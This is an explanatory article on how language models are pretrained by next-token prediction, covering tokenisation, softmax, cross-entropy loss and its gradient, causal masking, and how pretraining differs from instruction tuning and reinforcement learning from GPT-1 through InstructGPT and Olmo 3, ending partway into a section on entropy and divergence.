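# Next-token prediction on web text: how language models are pretrained without explicit instructions

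## How next-token prediction trains a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train these models in stages, and pretraining is the first and longest. A training program runs billions or trillions of words through the network, most of them from public web pages, and adjusts the network's numbers (its weights) so that the words that actually came next receive higher probability. This produces a base model, which continues text. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it further on instructions with good responses and on scores for its own outputs. These later stages are together called post-training.

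The idea of predicting text is much older than today's language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, trace it to the late 1940s and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter, and told them the right letter whenever they missed. In one example, the player guessed the opening THE unaided, but had to be told the R, O and O of ROOM before guessing the M. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM later coined the term "language model" for programs that counted short sequences of words. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a neural language model in 2003, and the transformer, the network design behind most large models today, followed in 2017.

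During pretraining, nobody tells the model in words what to do, labels the tasks it should learn, or explains how to predict well. Yet base models learn grammar, facts, translation and some arithmetic. Evolution also produced abilities without any description of how to achieve them. It is harder to say how much of a model's ability comes from the objective and how much from the text. Answering that requires first understanding what a single training step does, using the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" from a web page as an example.

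### Tokens and targets

A neural network operates on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, or symbols) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method for building the vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, while rare words are split into several tokens.

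OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. Because the text developers use to build these vocabularies is mostly English, words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

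Suppose the tokeniser cuts the example into six tokens: "Water", " boils", " at", " 100", " degrees" and " Celsius". The training program makes two copies of this list, one without the last token and one without the first. When the copies are lined up, each token in the first is paired with the token that follows it in the example.

| Context | Target |
|---|---|
| Water | boils |
| Water boils | at |
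| Water boils at | 100 |
| Water boils at 100 | degrees |
| Water boils at 100 degrees | Celsius |

Six tokens give five training pairs, and in general n+1 tokens give n. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, describes the same shift with five tokens and four targets. The shift takes little computation. A corpus of a trillion tokens holds nearly a trillion training examples, and no one has to write any of them.

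In practice, developers fill the model's whole context window, which was 8,192 tokens for Llama 3 during training, and they join documents that are too short, with a special end-of-text token between them, as the chapter *Transformers* of the same textbook explains. *Modular TTT* (2026), a study of alternative network designs, joined all its documents into one stream of tokens and cut it into sequences of 2,048 or 4,096. The sentence about water would therefore be somewhere inside such a sequence, and its context would include whatever came before it, such as the earlier paragraphs of the page and perhaps the end of an unrelated document.

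### From scores to probabilities

For each token number, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. It passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this division for the Llama family. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into scores called logits, one for every entry in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the five positions of the example would produce 5 × 50,257 logits, or about a quarter of a million.

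A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities the program applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. All tokens share the same denominator, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if their logits stay the same.

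All five positions go through the network in the same pass, so the input list contains " boils" right next to "Water". If attention could use it, the network could score perfectly on the first pair by copying, and would learn nothing about water. Transformers for language modelling therefore include a causal mask. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, then uses its own softmax to turn the scores into weights. Before that softmax, the program adds minus infinity to the scores for later positions and leaves the scores for the current and earlier positions unchanged. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

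The vector at " at" thus depends only on "Water", " boils" and " at". One run produces the same five predictions as five separate runs on five separate contexts, which is much of what makes the method practical. Without the mask, a developer would need a separate run for every prefix of every document to get as many predictions that don't use later tokens.

### The loss

For each position the program now takes the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and computes its negative logarithm. The average over all positions is the loss, also known as cross-entropy:

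L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

In this formula, x_t is the token at position t, the tokens x_1 to x_(t−1) are its context, and T is the number of tokens predicted. If the model gives the true token a probability of 1, the loss for that token is 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.693, as Raschka calculates, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.605. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the true token approaches zero, so it heavily penalizes a model for all but ruling out a token that then occurs.

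The logarithm also connects the loss on individual tokens to the probability of the whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so a lower loss on a text means the model gives that text a higher probability. Sun and colleagues point out that modelling whole sequences directly would be infeasible, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10^28 sequences of just six tokens. A model that predicts one token at a time only has to assign probabilities to those 50,257 tokens at each step.

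People often report the loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, taken in the same base as the logarithm. Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. (With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The probabilities give the same result directly, since their product is 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4.

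Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity only allows a fair comparison between models with the same tokeniser, because it is based on an average per token. A tokeniser that cuts a text into more pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more of them, so the perplexity falls even though the model has not improved.

The loss formula has no term for truth, so, as Raschka points out, it does not distinguish true statements from errors, fiction or outdated material in the training text. If a web page said that water boils at 100 degrees Fahrenheit, " Fahrenheit" would be the correct next token at that position, and training on the page would make the model more likely to predict it there.

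### The gradient on the scores

Suppose that after "Water boils at 100 degrees" the network gives " Celsius" a probability of 0.50, " C" 0.25, " Fahrenheit" 0.15, and all other tokens combined 0.10. The true token is " Celsius", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.50, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit.

To lower it, the training program needs the gradient: for each logit, the rate at which the loss would rise if that logit rose a little. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

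loss = −z_true + ln Σ_u e^(z_u)

and the derivative with respect to any logit z_v is simply p_v − y_v, where y_v is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. In words, the gradient on each logit is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers a helpful gloss on the result, as the difference between the probability that the model assigned and what actually happened.

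Gradient descent moves each number against its gradient. The table shows what one step of size 1 does when the program applies it directly to the logits. (The starting logits are one set that gives the stated probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of them would change nothing.)

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Celsius" (true) | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
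| " C" | 1.31 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 1.06 | 0.16 |
| " Fahrenheit" | 0.80 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| everything else | 0.39 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The probability of " Celsius" rises to about 0.67 and the loss falls to about 0.41. Treating the rest of the vocabulary as one outcome simplifies the calculation but barely changes the result. If thousands of tokens shared the last 0.10, each would have a tiny gradient, and " Celsius" would end at about 0.66.

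The gradients always add up to zero, so the upward push on the true token's score equals the total downward push on the other tokens' scores. This downward push is divided in proportion to the probability the network gave each of the other tokens, so the scores of very unlikely ones barely change. When the network gives the true token a probability close to 1, all the gradients shrink towards zero, so well-predicted tokens contribute almost nothing to training.

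The pretraining loss formula includes only the true token's probability. When training raises that probability, the other tokens lose probability because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to 1. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where training often penalises bad outputs explicitly.

In the example, the training step lowers the probability of " C" because the page had " Celsius", even though " C" is also a good way to finish the sentence. On another page that has "100 degrees C", the step raises the probability of " C" instead. Over many pages, the increases and decreases balance when the probability of " C" matches the share of pages on which it comes next, a share that no single training example contains.

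### From the scores to the weights

A training program can adjust the logits only by changing the weights, because the logits are outputs that the network computes afresh for every text. Backpropagation converts a gradient on these outputs into a gradient on every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

The program starts with the last matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit measures how well the network's final vector at that position matches the token's row. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector as Wᵀ(p − y), where W is the matrix, p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with a 1 for the true token and 0 elsewhere. Moving the vector against this gradient moves it towards the row for " Celsius" and away from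 the average of all the rows, weighted by their probabilities. The program then calculates gradients for each layer in turn, from the one that produced the vector down to the embeddings of "Water" and " boils". This gives a number for every weight that measures how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimiser, the part of the program that carries out gradient descent, uses these numbers to adjust all the weights by a small amount.

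The program updates the weights once per batch of text. The network makes all its predictions for the batch with the same weights, and the program averages their losses before making the update. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, correctly describes training as a loop of guessing, checking and updating, but simplifies the schedule by showing an update after every word of "Mary had a little lamb". The biggest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used batches of 3.2 million tokens, so the prediction of " Celsius" would have had roughly a three-millionth share in determining the direction of the update. The larger runs in *Modular TTT* made 100,000 updates over 104.9 billion tokens, or about a million tokens per update.

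The model uses the same weights to predict the next token at every position in every document. A change that makes " Celsius" more probable after "Water boils at 100 degrees" therefore also slightly alters how it handles text about melting points, oven recipes and tax law. These side effects can improve or worsen other predictions, but averaging over the batch favours changes that lower the loss on many texts at once. Raschka credits this sharing of weights for a model's ability to produce sensible continuations that never appeared word for word in its training data. This is a plausible account of how training on separate predictions could produce general abilities, though we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone how general they would be.

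### Training and generation

During training, the context always consists of the true earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the network gives " at" a probability of only 0.02 after "Water boils" and would have continued with " over" instead. The loss at that position is high, but the next context is still "Water boils at", because that is the text on the page. Teacher forcing and the mask together allow all positions to train in parallel, since every context is available in advance.

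When a model generates text, its weights stay fixed, and each next token is chosen using the model's predictions because no existing text supplies it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the context "So long and thanks for", after which their example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Separate software picks one of these at random, weighted by probability. If it picks "all", the network computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", and "the" rises to 0.77. Each new token requires another pass through the network, which can't begin until the previous token has been chosen.

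Pretraining does not determine how the software chooses a token from the model's probabilities. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can sharpen or flatten the probabilities by dividing the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The same trained network can therefore produce cautious or erratic text, depending on the temperature.

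Training and generation also give the network different contexts. The earlier tokens come from the corpus during training, but during generation a growing share of them are tokens the model generated, including poor ones. In the example, plain sampling before the training step would produce " Fahrenheit" 15% of the time. The model would then predict the next token from a false statement about water, and nothing in the procedure would correct it.

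### What the text supplies and what people choose

Descriptions of pretraining often have the model "shown a context and asked to predict" the next token. Taken literally, the showing consists of placing a list of whole numbers in the network's input, and there is no asking. No question in words accompanies the numbers. The network returns probabilities for the next token because its last layer can return nothing else. Nor does anyone tell it the answer in the way that Shannon told the players of his game. The list of targets never enters the network as something to read; the loss function uses it, outside, and the network changes only through the resulting adjustment of its weights. If a web page happens to contain a question or a command, its words are tokens like any others, each with a target of its own. (Instruction tuning, a later stage, does supply tasks in words.)

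Researchers call this kind of training self-supervised learning. In ordinary supervised learning, someone has to label the data. In CSET's example, a developer training a tumour detector needs X-ray images labelled as showing tumours or not. Text doesn't need separate labels, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. Raschka calls "teach" a convenient shorthand for this process, because the model isn't given grammar lessons or tables of facts.

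People still make many decisions, though these can be easy to miss because the text has no labels. They choose the corpus, and Raschka lists collection, filtering, deduplication, language balance and the placement of document boundaries among the choices that influence what a model can learn. They also choose the tokeniser, which determines the units the model predicts. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an open project to build AI search agents, trained a tokeniser with 32,768 entries on the first two billion characters of its data.

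Developers also choose the architecture. The Greenhouse model has 34 layers and a context of 2,048 tokens, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers. Despite such differences, Sun and colleagues observe that next-token prediction with the same general type of transformer has remained remarkably consistent across most major models.

The optimiser's most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. No theory gives the best value in advance, so developers search for it. *OptiSelect* (2026), a study of how optimisers interact with the choice of data, tested a range of learning rates for each optimiser at each model size. The Greenhouse developers changed the batch size during training, doubling it three times from 262,144 tokens to 2,097,152. They reasoned that when a model is still poor, a little text is enough to show which way its weights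 should move, so large batches early on would waste data. The changes appear as sudden breaks in the model's loss curve.

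## How it differs from training on instructions

Unlike pretraining, instruction tuning gives the model tasks in words, but both methods usually use the same loss.

### Two training examples

The sentence about water is a fragment of a web page in pretraining, but in instruction tuning it could be the response to a request.

| | Pretraining | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", somewhere on a web page | "State the boiling point of water." followed by "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" |
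| Who wrote the targets | The author of the page, for human readers | A person or another model, as an example of a good response |
| Targets that count | Every token that has a context | The response tokens only |
| Is the task named? | Only if the page happens to name one | Yes, in the instruction |
| Typical amount of data | Trillions of tokens | Thousands to millions of examples |

For instruction tuning, the training program joins the instruction and the response into one sequence, with special tokens to mark where each begins. The network predicts every next token as before. The program then gives the loss at each position a multiplier, m_t:

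L = −Σ m_t ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) / Σ m_t

In pretraining, m_t is 1 everywhere. In instruction tuning, it is usually 1 for response tokens and 0 for all others. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, used these values. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) describes the same method for Jais, a model built mainly for Arabic. Its developers kept the pretraining objective and backpropagated only on the answer tokens.

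Suppose the instruction about water takes seven tokens and the response six. Leaving aside the special markers, the sequence has 12 targets, but only the six response tokens count toward the loss. The instruction still affects training because it is part of the context for every response token, and the gradient flows back through attention to the weights that process the instruction.

The usual reason for this, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that loss on the prompt (the text that the user supplies) wastes gradient signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts. Suppose the loss averages 3 nats on the six instruction targets, because it is hard to guess what a user will ask, and 0.5 nats on the six response targets. If all 12 targets counted, the average would be 1.75 nats, and six-sevenths of the loss would come from predicting the instruction.

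Still, developers can depart from this convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction tokens too, which makes the loss almost the same as in pretraining, apart from the text. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues tried 35 combinations of multipliers for prompt and response tokens on five base models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. The conventional setting never gave the best average score. Setting both multipliers to 1, as in pretraining, was best for only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best combination beat the convention by about 6.55% on average, though some of that is probably luck, since the best of 35 settings will tend to beat any single setting chosen in advance. In many cases, training on the prompts alone also improved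 instruction following over the base model, which is hard to explain if the improvement comes only from the written responses.

The amounts of data differ far more than the losses do. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3, a small open model, used 8 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 37.5 billion unique tokens in all of its post-training, about 200 times fewer. Developers only have to collect web pages that people have already written, but someone has to write, generate or select every instruction and response. Chatterjee and colleagues used three instruction datasets that vary in size and source. LIMA has about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, many from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Alpaca-Cleaned has 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated, and Tülu-v2 has 326,000 from a mixture of sources.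 As LIMA's sources suggest, the same forum answer could be pretraining text in one run and an example response in another.

Reinforcement learning differs more from pretraining, because the model generates the text it is trained on. McGoldrick (2026) compares the two in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*. In pretraining, a token becomes more probable because it came next in an existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a task, a checking program or another model scores the response, and the tokens of a high-scoring response become more probable. For the question about water, one attempt might end in "212 degrees Fahrenheit" and another in "90 degrees Celsius", and the checker would reward only the first, even if no page in the corpus phrased it that way. McGoldrick likens the difference to that between a chess program that predicts the move a grandmaster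 would play and one that has explored the possible games and picks the move most likely to win.

### What a base model does with a request

A base model often continues a request as if it were part of a document. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a French prompt requesting a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it began with another question, about what one can learn from socks. When asked the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped.

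These continuations are reasonable predictions. On the web, writing assignments often appear in lists with other assignments, and exam questions often come before answer choices. Nothing in these contexts indicates that a helpful reply should follow.

Newer base models do the same. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching guide, compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3-8B, a model from December 2025, on the same prompts. The base version responded to "List three causes of World War I." with what looked like a page from a homework-help site, including user names, ID numbers and timestamps. On other prompts it got stuck repeating variations of one question. The guide used a temperature of 0.1, which makes such loops more likely.

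A base model that fails to answer a question may still be capable of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to bring out the contrast, and they report that GPT-3 answers the question about the code roughly half the time. They add that these samples understate what it can do, because the prompts did not set up a question-and-answer format. Users of GPT-3 had to arrange the context so that an answer was the likely continuation. Fortune (2022) wrote that a customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get more phrases of the same kind instead.

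### Labelled datasets and GPT-1

Developers left instructions out of pretraining because they had very few to include. Before 2018, a developer who wanted a program to judge the sentiment of a review, or to answer questions about a passage, normally collected a labelled dataset for that one task. Some of these datasets were small, such as one with about 5,700 examples for rating how similar two sentences are. One of the largest had about 550,000 examples for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Labels for one of these tasks could not serve as labels for the other. Most things people do with language had no labelled dataset, whereas plain text was abundant.

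In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues combined training on unlabeled text with training on labeled examples. They first trained a 12-layer transformer, now known as GPT-1, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each task, they then added a small output layer and continued training on that task's labels. In this second stage, they mainly maximized the log-probability of the correct label, but also kept the next-token loss on the task's text at half weight. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. When they trained the same network without pretraining, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

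The labelled stage didn't use written instructions either. To test whether one sentence followed from another, the program joined the two with a dollar sign, and the new output layer returned a label. The researchers selected the task by choosing which layer to attach.

Radford and colleagues also tested the pretrained model without any labeled examples. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, for example, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Scores on these makeshift tests rose steadily over the course of pretraining. They suggested that the model was learning to perform tasks because doing so improved its predictions of text. A year later, OpenAI made this idea the basis of GPT-2.

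### GPT-2 and the tasks in web text

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues noted that the two most ambitious attempts to train a single model on many language tasks had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. Machine learning systems typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. If each task counts as one example, researchers would have to build hundreds or thousands of datasets. Radford and colleagues instead looked for a corpus that already contained the tasks.

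Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was big enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible. An earlier project had therefore kept only the documents most similar to its target test. Radford and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to avoid assumptions about which tasks the model would face. Instead, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), on the theory that other people had found those pages interesting, educational or funny. The 45 million links, none from after December 2017, gave slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text after cleaning and deduplication. The team removed Wikipedia, since many test datasets draw on it, and called the result WebText.

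"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" lists translations that occur naturally in its training corpus, WebText. One writer denies being the cleverest man in the world and adds, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]." A news story quotes a Canadian candidate's French post and then translates it as "Lie lie and something will always remain." Someone named Burr hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. These writers were explaining themselves to readers, but a model can predict the bracketed English much better if it relates it to the French just before it.

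The team trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and gave the name GPT-2 to the largest. They then tested it on standard tasks without any further training, using only the context to indicate what they wanted. (BLEU and ROUGE, in the table below, measure word overlap with human translations and summaries. F1 does the same for short answers.)

| Task | Cue in the context | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
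|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (the CoQA dataset) | The passage, earlier questions and answers, then "A:" | 55 F1 | Humans: 89 |
| Summarising news | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
| English to French | Pairs of sentences joined by "=" | 5 BLEU | Slightly below word-by-word substitution |
| French to English | The same | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
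| Factual questions | Examples of questions with answers | 4.1% correct | Smallest of the four models: at most 1.0% |

GPT-2's most impressive result was on CoQA, where it matched or beat three of the four baseline systems without using the dataset's more than 127,000 training examples. It could not have memorised the answers, because CoQA came out after the last link in WebText. Some of the passages were in WebText, which the researchers estimate added 0.5 to 1 point to its score. GPT-2 also often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

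The other results were weak. GPT-2's summaries often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash, and scored barely above random sentences. Still, removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so this piece of internet slang was acting as an instruction even though nobody had trained the model to treat it as one. The translation scores look better given how little French was in the training data. The team had deliberately filtered out non-English pages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in WebText, roughly 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired texts had used. They judged GPT-2's performance without further training to be far from usable in practice.

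### The shared-minimum argument

The GPT-2 paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect that predicting plain text can teach tasks. One can write a labelled translation example as a single sequence containing the words "translate to french", an English text and its French translation. Supervised training counts the loss only on the French text, while next-token prediction, the unsupervised objective, counts it on the whole sequence. Radford and colleagues describe the supervised objective as the same one "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence", and conclude that the global minimum of the unsupervised objective, the lowest loss any model could reach, is also the global minimum of the supervised one.

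To see why, split the loss on such sequences into two parts:

total loss = loss on the instruction and English text + loss on the French text

As with " Celsius" and " C" after "100 degrees", the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model flexible enough to match them everywhere minimises both parts of the loss. Since the second part is the supervised loss, no model trained only on translation could do better on it. Minimising the second part does not necessarily minimise the first, because a model could predict the French perfectly and still be bad at predicting which English text someone will want translated. The same reasoning applies to instruction tuning, where setting m_t to 0 for the prompt leaves only the second part.

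Real models, however, never reach the global minimum, because they have a limited number of weights and training ends while the loss is still falling. GPT-2, for example, underfitted WebText, so its loss would have kept improving with more training. The two objectives can lead to quite different models when training stops short of the minimum. Suppose that translated passages make up one in a million tokens of the corpus, and that a model's loss on them is 2 nats higher than it needs to be. This adds only 0.000002 nats to its average loss, which a tiny improvement on ordinary prose would offset. In supervised training on translations, the same weakness would add the full 2 nats.

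Radford and colleagues saw this problem and asked whether one can, in practice, train on the unsupervised objective until it converges. In preliminary experiments in the simplified setting, with tasks laid out as neat sequences, they found that sufficiently large models learned to perform several tasks, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They had no such result for ordinary web text. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn to infer and perform the tasks people demonstrate in writing, and presented their tests of GPT-2 as a way to check.

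That reading of the argument seems right. The argument shows that predicting text need not conflict with learning a task if the corpus contains that task, but it gives no estimate of how much a model of a given size will learn. It also assumes that the web's examples resemble the ones a developer would choose. A model that reached the minimum loss on WebText would translate the way people on the web do, including their mistakes and jokes. The paper's stronger evidence is that larger models did better on the tasks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), predicted further gains from more computing power and data because the tasks are a subset of language modelling.

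### GPT-3 and in-context learning

OpenAI tested this prediction with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave three reasons for wanting to do without labelled datasets. Collecting one for every useful task was impractical. Large models trained on narrow datasets might also learn accidental patterns and get scores that overstated their ability. Finally, people usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples to perform a new language task.

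"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes tests that put the instruction or examples in GPT-3's context and left its weights unchanged, which the paper calls in-context learning. In zero-shot tests, the context held only a description of the task in words. One-shot tests added one worked example, and few-shot tests added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result listed |
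|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (%) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

On CoQA, the score rose from GPT-2's 55 to GPT-3's 81.5 in about a year, still without training on the dataset. The progress in translation probably comes partly from the corpus, because this time OpenAI kept pages in other languages, which made up 7% of the words. A software bug left some test material in the training data, but the researchers found that it had little effect on most scores.

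On tests like LAMBADA, the examples in a prompt seem mainly to specify the task. LAMBADA requires the last word of a sentence, but nothing in the text shows that the sentence must end there, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue it. Several fill-in-the-blank examples made the format clear and raised accuracy by 10 points, though a single example lowered it. Brown and colleagues did not determine how often GPT-3 learns something new from its context and how often it recognises a task from pretraining, but they suspected that this varies by task.

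GPT-3 also did poorly on some tasks. It scored 49.4% at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, no better than chance, even with examples. On reading questions from high-school exams it scored 46.8%, against 90% for the best model trained on that dataset. Brown and colleagues thought the training objective might be partly to blame, because it weights every token equally, regardless of which predictions matter most. They added that a virtual assistant might need to pursue goals as well as predict text. Their suggested remedies included learning the objective from people and using reinforcement learning.

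### InstructGPT and what instructions added

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Customers did not often send GPT-3 instructions, so the team had contractors write the first batch.

The training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Next, for another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs from best to worst, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, GPT-3 generated responses to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on the demonstrations.

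The contractors who judged the results preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had carefully chosen examples in its context. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the results did not simply reflect the tastes of the people who trained the model.

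Stating the task in words accounted for only part of the improvement. The team also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that these collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while more than half of customer requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

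All of this took little computing power compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second). Training on the demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining figure. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The small amount of computing does not prove this alone, but other results are consistent with it. More than 96% of the instruction data was in English, yet InstructGPT followed requests in French and answered questions about code, although it sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several academic tests, including translation from French. The team recovered most of the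 loss by mixing next-token prediction on the pretraining text back into training. Later researchers tested the "unlocking" idea more directly by training models on very small amounts of instruction data.

### Current practice

Developers now put every assistant they release through post-training, usually with more stages than InstructGPT had. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe one such process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, since they released their data and the intermediate and final versions of their models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code, and questions with answers, and completed the base model with a stage of training on long documents. They then made assistants through three further stages: instruction tuning, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning.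 For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings.

The boundary between the stages has also become less sharp. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100 billion selected tokens to prepare the base model for post-training. They also made research versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Outside researchers cannot always check what a model could do before post-training. Alibaba, for example, did not release the base model for Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of Olmo 3.

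McGoldrick accepts "next-token predictor" as a fair description of a base model, but thinks it is misleading for the assistants people use. An assistant still generates one token at a time, but its probabilities also reflect which responses people preferred and which attempts at a problem succeeded. Next-token prediction can be the only objective in one stage of training, but every current assistant has also been trained on other objectives.

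## What the mathematics shows

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss on a large body of text. Some consequences of a low loss follow from mathematics alone. Most of them concern an ideal predictor, and applying them to trained models requires further assumptions.

### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that on the web "Water boils at 100 degrees" continues with " Celsius" 60% of the time, " C" 30% and " Fahrenheit" 10%. Write p for these true frequencies and q for the model's probabilities. The expected loss at this position splits into two parts:

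−Σ p_v log q_v = −Σ p_v log p_v + Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v)

The term −Σ p_v log p_v is the entropy of the text at this point, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. It does not contain q, so training cannot reduce it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is the extra loss caused by wrong probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, three possible models compare as follows.

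| Probabilities for " Celsius", " C", " Fahrenheit" | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.295 | 0 | 1.295 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.295 | 0.151 | 1.446 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.295 | 1.380 | 2.675 |

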